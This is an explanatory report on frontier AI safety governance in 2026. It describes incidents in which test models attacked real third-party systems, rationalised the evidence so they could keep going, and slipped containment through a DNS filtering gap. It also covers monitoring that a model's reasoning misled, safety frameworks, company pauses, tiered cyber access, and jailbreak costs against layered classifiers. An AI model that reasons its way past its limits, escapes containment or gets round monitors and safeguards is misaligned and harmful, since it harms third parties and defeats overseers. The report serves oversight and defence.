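The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

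Anthropic's explanation changed considerably over the next two months. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were offline. It was also somewhat encouraged that the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself. For the September assessment, researchers re-ran the models from various points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model kept attacking in most of its re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

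Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. These findings make the incident less worrying, but the model still attacked a third party's computers while pursuing only its assigned exercise.

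In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the two newer models. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not detected this behaviour at all, because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would also have missed it, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents, but the testers had switched such protections off to measure the model's full ability.

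Keeping the machines offline would have prevented these break-ins, but it makes some tests less realistic. AISI deliberately gave models internet access in its own cyber tests. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In AISI tests that OpenAI described, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. AISI had not told the agents what they could and could not do online, and said this may have contributed to their actions.

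### How safety frameworks turn results into duties

Test results create no obligation by themselves, so developers commit to acting on them in safety frameworks, the published policies that tie results to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation organisation METR, traces these policies to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies. Their common elements include conditions for halting development, an intention to elicit a model's full ability, and some form of oversight, though METR stresses that each policy is different.

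The differences are easy to see in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by what a model can do, and crossing it creates duties during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its threshold on added harm. A model crosses it by helping attackers enough to add expected damage on a severe scale from high-impact attacks. The company runs tests meant to give warning before a model gets that far, and reviews a written argument for safety before general release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in February 2026, has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research but no formal one for cyberattack. Anthropic still tests for this capability, and restricted Mythos Preview largely because of it, but such decisions depend more on its management's judgement than on a rule.

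An outsider therefore could not work out from one set of cyber scores what each company has to do. The same scores might lead OpenAI to stop a training run and Google DeepMind to delay a launch, while Anthropic would use them to inform a discussion. Outsiders can hold a company to a written threshold. Discretion lets a company respond to a danger that its policy did not anticipate, but makes it hard to show that the company has broken a promise.

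Anthropic's February revision also removed its best-known promise, made in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The earlier policy had left room to relax its requirements if a less careful developer pushed ahead dangerously. Anthropic explained that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It replaced the commitment with public safety goals and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

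Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation. The dispute is about whether a company should slow down alone. Anthropic does favour slowing down if others do the same, and in its September assessment it supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development".

Anthropic's argument against pausing when others don't is strongest for a long pause, during which others could overtake it and its influence on the industry would shrink. The argument is much weaker for a pause of a few weeks to fix a known fault.

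### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI took several short pauses in 2026 without waiting for its competitors. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

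OpenAI extended its monitoring during the August pause. Small detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) points out that other research, including some from Anthropic, has found that such reasoning doesn't reliably reveal a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

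A real case soon tested the new system. On 20 September, an agent was working on a training task that involved searching a stored, offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. That was much longer than one would expect from the 30-minute rule the company had announced a month earlier.

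OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work was safe enough to continue. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, but monitoring caught it. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, the wider decision came a few hours after a separate disclosure on 25 September, when OpenAI said it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites.

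The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers of the network. The company said it expected to pause again as AI develops. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on 23 October that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI also built a central control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system cuts off the model where the computation runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

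These pauses show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks and keep competing, but they provide little evidence about whether one would stop for a year. OpenAI was also repairing containment, a problem with a fairly clear finishing point. A company that paused because it could not tell whether its model was aligned might not know what would justify restarting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a distant goal, because new abilities keep emerging at each level of capability.

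### Models in use inside the company

Most early discussion of testing was about whether to release a model to the public. But a company's own staff usually use it first, often with broader access than any customer has. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that internal use might need its own evaluations because a coding assistant, for example, could insert subtle flaws into the company's software.

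OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. A model that works for hours has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use. Staff use was in effect another productive round of testing, but it took place on real systems.

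In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a more formal procedure with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

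Before the move, staff test how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor. One test replays records of real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see what the new model would do in the same situations. The company also installs the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public, and continues to monitor everything its frontier models do. By default, employees who use Codex must have another system check risky actions first. This is much stricter than a single test before launch, but it still relies heavily on the kind of alignment tests that gave Anthropic no warning about Mythos 5. The Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision but does not have to examine every one.

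Outside rules cover this stage only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

### Who judges the developer's judgement

Shevlane and colleagues argued that a developer's own testing is indispensable because its researchers know the model best and have the deepest access. They also wanted outside researchers to study the model and independent auditors to judge whether it was safe to deploy, and suggested that risky training runs might eventually need approval from a regulator or auditor. Without outside scrutiny, the company that profits from a release also sets the threshold, designs the test, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and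 interprets the result.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported bad news about their own models in 2026. OpenAI gave its model the highest danger rating and accepted delays because of it. Anthropic searched for incidents that the affected organisations had not noticed, and later published a harsher account of them than its first. But the first account was too favourable to Anthropic, and it went uncorrected for weeks while the public and policymakers were forming a view. A developer can be honest and still start with the conclusion that suits it, especially when it is working quickly and the evidence includes a model's plausible explanation of its own conduct.

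Outsiders also have difficulty telling how well a company's internal checks work. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders would find it even harder to establish whether management listens to such a team.

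Outside evaluators have already found problems that companies missed, sometimes indirectly. Anthropic's original search missed its fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company discovered while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely and found no further case as serious. Transluce, another evaluation organisation, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September.

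Outside evaluators have gained more access as a result of these incidents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote their own reports on the Hugging Face break-in. For the Claude incidents, Anthropic gave METR transcripts from outside the period in question and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that anyone could check its analysis. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure workplace on site, conversations with staff, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

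METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it far more access than a few days with a finished model, which would tell an evaluator little about how the company trained the model or what happened during internal use. But it also makes the evaluator dependent on the company, which may not invite back an evaluator that annoys it. Auditors in other industries face the same problem. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

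## Releasing a model in stages and to selected users

A developer whose model has passed its internal reviews still has to decide who outside the company may use it, and how. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face described six options. A fully closed model stays inside the company. In a gradual or staged release, the developer widens access over months. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's website, and API access lets their software send it requests. With downloadable access, the developer releases the weights, and in a fully open release it also releases the training data and code. As a release becomes more open, more people can study the model, but the developer has less control over what they do with it.

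Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it describes a schedule rather than a level of access. A company can release a model in stages whether it eventually publishes the model in full or never intends to release the weights.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, who later led the 2023 paper on model evaluation, argued for the middle of the range. He proposed that developers offer controlled use of a model instead of handing over the software. They have to limit what people can do with the model and stop them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. A cloud service makes both possible because the weights stay on the developer's machines. It also lets a developer set different limits for different users, as the leading companies now do for their models' hacking capabilities.

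### GPT-2

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at a staged release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

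Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners looked for signs of harm. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so holding back the full model no longer achieved much.

Some researchers dismissed the original warnings about GPT-2 as publicity. Others complained that OpenAI was keeping academics from checking its work, while anyone with enough money could rebuild the model. Two graduate students from Brown University rebuilt it and published their version in August, after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The absence of misuse doesn't settle the dispute, because it could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that the delay gave people time to prepare.

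### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much more specific evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its staff had already used the model to find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners. They include the large cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The others are Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan both their own code and open-source code.

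Anthropic expected partners to search their code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, and secure the devices on their networks. Partners could also do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

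On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing now had about 200 members, or at most one for every thousand in that group. Its reach was wider than this share suggests, because many members maintain software that millions of others use.

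### One model with two sets of safeguards

Selecting hundreds of thousands of users individually would have been impractical for Anthropic. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Classifiers check Fable 5's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When they detect one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. For a small group of biologists, it planned a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

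This closely follows Shevlane's idea. The developer can open or close a subject for a particular customer without training another model. But anyone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers reaches the same model that the vetted defenders use, so the safety of the public release depends heavily on how well those classifiers work. In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release at this level, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. When it launched Fable 5 soon afterwards, it had decided that its own were ready. The US government ordered both models suspended later in June, and they have since returned to service.

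On 6 October Anthropic opened the less restricted versions to applications, through an expanded scheme that also absorbed Glasswing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
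| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models, and the tiers differ in how much the cyber safeguards block. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits to everyone. To qualify for the top tier, even a company that runs a power grid has to show both that it is authorised to test such systems and which tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government, but for current models it moves Glasswing members into the tier without a new review.

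Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate permission for each service. Usually, the firm's staff run the model and the client receives a finished report, without prompting the model or seeing its raw output.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began with a wider group, launching a pilot in February 2026 for people who needed its models for security work that the usual safeguards might block (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from the owner or from someone planning a break-in, so OpenAI looked for evidence about the person as well as the request. In April, a week after Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's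 *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposes objective criteria and increasingly automated checks instead. OpenAI still released its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first to a limited set of vetted organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With the access given to verified defenders, it wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool to do so and tried it on a local test service.

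In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. For this kind of request, then, nearly all refusals come from the model's training rather than from the filters alone. OpenAI chose requests suited to the Red tier, so the figures don't measure how often Blue members are blocked on routine defensive work.

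Anthropic mainly varies the filters around one model, whereas OpenAI also varies the model. Someone who evades the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol still has to get past its trained refusals. But OpenAI has to build, test and guard a second model that lacks many of those refusals.

In other respects, the two companies have become more alike. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals, and OpenAI has become stricter as its models have become more dangerous. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, as Critical and at first offered it only to selected Daybreak Red customers, whose API requests must by default come from approved networks. Google has a similar scheme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

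### How companies check users, and where the checks fail

Identity is the easiest thing to verify. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also show that it does this work professionally, for example through an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

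A criminal may find it easier to steal a verified account than to invent a convincing company. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even in its lowest tier and will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves. Anyone who copies such a key can use the account until the key expires.

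It is much harder to check whether a verified user has permission to attack a particular system. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Organisations also attest to many of their own security controls, such as background checks on staff. These promises give Anthropic grounds to remove a member who breaks them, but they would not stop a dishonest employee from attacking a system without permission.

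The model may also go beyond what an honest user has authorised. OpenAI built a test in which the model works on a difficult task near easily hacked services that it must leave alone. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had trained the model to stay within bounds and based the test on the Hugging Face break-in, so the rate might be higher in unfamiliar situations.

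Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Stricter vetting of Glasswing applicants would probably not have prevented this, because the weak point was the vendor.

Companies rely on monitoring to catch what vetting misses, but monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic began storing all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some organisations are exempt, however, and can use the verification programme without any data retention. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated alerts, so for now Anthropic admits only exempt organisations to the programme there. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about who is using a model, and why, when requests come through another company's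 platform.

Monitoring can also deter the people the programmes are meant to help. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. OpenAI replied that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

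### Who chooses and who waits

These programmes let private companies decide whose systems get protected first. Just Security calls Glasswing a promising start but argues it leaves too much to individual companies' judgement. The companies also have money at stake. Shao describes security as an important way for OpenAI to sell more to businesses. Several Glasswing launch partners sell security products, so early access may help them against competitors. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

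OpenAI uses objective criteria to select users. Anthropic now publishes detailed requirements too, and has suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Published requirements make favouritism easier to spot, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence. But Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists factors that applicants can do little about, such as the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. Under it, Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

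Small defenders such as schools, hospitals and utilities often run old systems and cannot afford the best protection. Just Security expects many of them to move to services run by a few large companies with early access, which would improve their security but concentrate responsibility. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting corporate customers leaves independent open-source maintainers exposed to automated tools that find flaws, even though large companies depend on their software.

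The developers have responded mostly with subsidies and wider eligibility. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. OpenAI also lets security companies such as CrowdStrike and IBM build its models into their products, so a hospital can benefit without applying, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. O'Shei's objection is now weaker on eligibility, since both companies accept individuals, but it still applies to capacity, because a volunteer with free access needs time to check the results and write fixes.

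Independent researchers still have less access to the higher tiers. Anthropic accepts them only for Defense Access, so they cannot get the tier meant for developing exploits, however skilled they are. OpenAI does accept approved individuals in Daybreak Red. Anthropic's restriction is fair in one respect, because a lone researcher has no employer to supervise the work, but having an employer is an imperfect substitute for a good record.

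Foreign governments had reason to complain in the spring. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* predicted that US interests would come first, and Just Security described European allies as sidelined. The White House was reportedly resisting a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. The June expansion did reach other countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. The joint reviews for Specialized Access mean that Anthropic no longer decides alone, but a European grid operator that wants the highest tier now depends on Washington as well as the company.

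The developers' strongest argument for making people wait is that an unrestricted release would give attackers the same tools as defenders on the same day. The argument weakens the longer defenders have to wait. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that estimate is right, defenders who spend six months getting access lose at least half of their head start, and possibly all of it.

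## Safeguards on a deployed model, and correction when they fail

Developers vet the users who get a less restricted model. Everyone else uses a public version such as Fable 5, and the developer often knows little about them. For these users, it relies on safeguards to keep the model from giving harmful help. OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards in its own products: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check traffic in real time, later detection on past conversations, and action against the people behind an attack.

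### The layers

Of the safeguards on a deployed model, refusal training costs the least to run. In post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it does so without any outside filter. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that this training steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them, so an unusual prompt may still elicit them. OpenAI has recently made this safeguard much stronger. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

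Classifiers are separate systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic screens Fable 5 for cyberattacks in two steps. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a second language model examines it, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, then added imitation jailbreaks and attacks written by automated red-teamers (programs that simulate attackers). It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because widespread abuse depends on them.

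The classifiers catch nearly every attempt when users don't try to hide what they are doing. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. They usually intervened early, but only after the model had done some of the work.

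An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time may miss this, so companies also search stored traffic for patterns across conversations. They can respond to a suspicious pattern with measures milder than a ban. For example, OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of ambiguous requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

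A banned user can open another account or reach the model through somebody else's application. O'Brien and colleagues note that finding such users may require identity checks and data sharing by firms between the developer and the user.

If three layers of safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers are less independent, because a prompt that disguises a request well enough to get past a classifier may also get past the model's trained refusals.

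### Why harmful and legitimate requests look alike

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. It intends to allow benign work, such as debugging, analysing logs and installing patches. The two groups in between are high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, and low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

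A penetration tester and a criminal may need the same exploit. The tester has the system owner's authorisation, but a criminal can falsely claim to have it. Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk work for all users of Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

Looking for vulnerabilities is harder to classify because defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic tries to draw the line by difficulty. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not those that only the most skilled experts would spot. The rule is awkward to enforce because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

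Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by adding a safety margin, setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, security researcher Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that the model rejected even harmless tasks like reading a blog post. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic initially diverted most requests to Opus 4.8 because it no longer trusted a narrow filter to be enough.

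### What rare attacks do to an accurate classifier

Even a very accurate classifier blocks far more innocent requests than attacks if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious ones and 0.5% of the rest. It would block 99 attacks and about 50,000 innocent requests.

| | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 9,999,900 |
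| Blocked | 99 | about 50,000 |
| Let through | 1 | about 9,950,000 |

If a filter stops 99 of 100 attacks but also blocks 50,000 innocent requests, only about one blocked request in 500 is an attack. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would stop less than one more attack on average, while halving the false alarms would spare 25,000 innocent requests. Whether stopping more attacks is worth the false alarms depends on how much damage the attacks would do. Few people would accept 50,000 false alarms to stop 99 spam messages, but people might accept them to stop 99 attempts to shut down a power grid.

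Adding a second classifier greatly reduces the number of innocent requests blocked. Suppose the classifier above passes the requests it flags to a second one, which clears 98% of the innocent requests it receives and still blocks 99% of the attacks. The whole system then blocks about 98 attacks and only 1,000 innocent requests. The second classifier costs more to run, but it reads only about 0.5% of the traffic. The fallback to Opus 4.8 also makes each false alarm less disruptive than an outright refusal would be.

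A company can't sensibly ban users after one flag, because by the same arithmetic it would ban about 500 innocent users for each attacker. Repeated flags are better evidence, but weaker than they seem. If false alarms were random, someone who sent 20 innocent requests would have only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of getting three or more flags. In practice, false alarms recur for the same security researchers and biologists, because their ordinary work resembles an attack. An account with dozens of flags may belong to a criminal or to a busy professional, and the company needs other evidence to tell which.

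The 99% catch rate applies to a single request. An attacker who tries 100 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of success, gets at least one through 63% of the time. But the attempts also leave about 99 blocked requests on the account that monitoring can detect.

### How much effort a bypass takes

No leading developer expects to stop every jailbreak, so testers measure how much work it takes to find one. They distinguish jailbreaks that unlock a single task from universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests and are much more dangerous. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

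Getting past a model's safeguards now takes much more effort in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, but more than 7 hours and a new attack to get past the later one's. Biology is among the best-defended subjects, however, and AISI usually found jailbreaks for other subjects much more easily. Basic methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were hardly any more robust than weaker ones, and robustness seemed to depend on how much effort the developer had put into defences.

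Cybersecurity is one of the harder subjects to safeguard because so much of it is dual-use. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions on topics such as exploitation. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short test and should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

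Other testers had less success. SC Media reports that a public bounty scheme drew about 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards added that were similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short and mostly simple offensive task, and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

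These figures are hard to compare because each tester uses different tasks and methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, tries to solve this by attacking several models in the same way. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of jailbreak, and estimated how much an attacker using it would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

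The $14,000 is an estimate for a low-skilled attacker using this toolkit. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, and AISI's experts had made progress against Fable 5 in an afternoon. The gap between models is probably the more reliable finding, because all four faced the same attacks. It also matters more to the public, since an attacker who fails with one model can try the next. But a model that is easier to jailbreak is a substitute only if it can do the job, so the price of a jailbreak has to be considered alongside what the model can do afterwards.

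Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described Fable 5's protections to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades". AISI makes a similar point more hopefully, saying that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay attackers from getting an ability cheaply, which gives defenders time to use it first.

### Correcting a model after release

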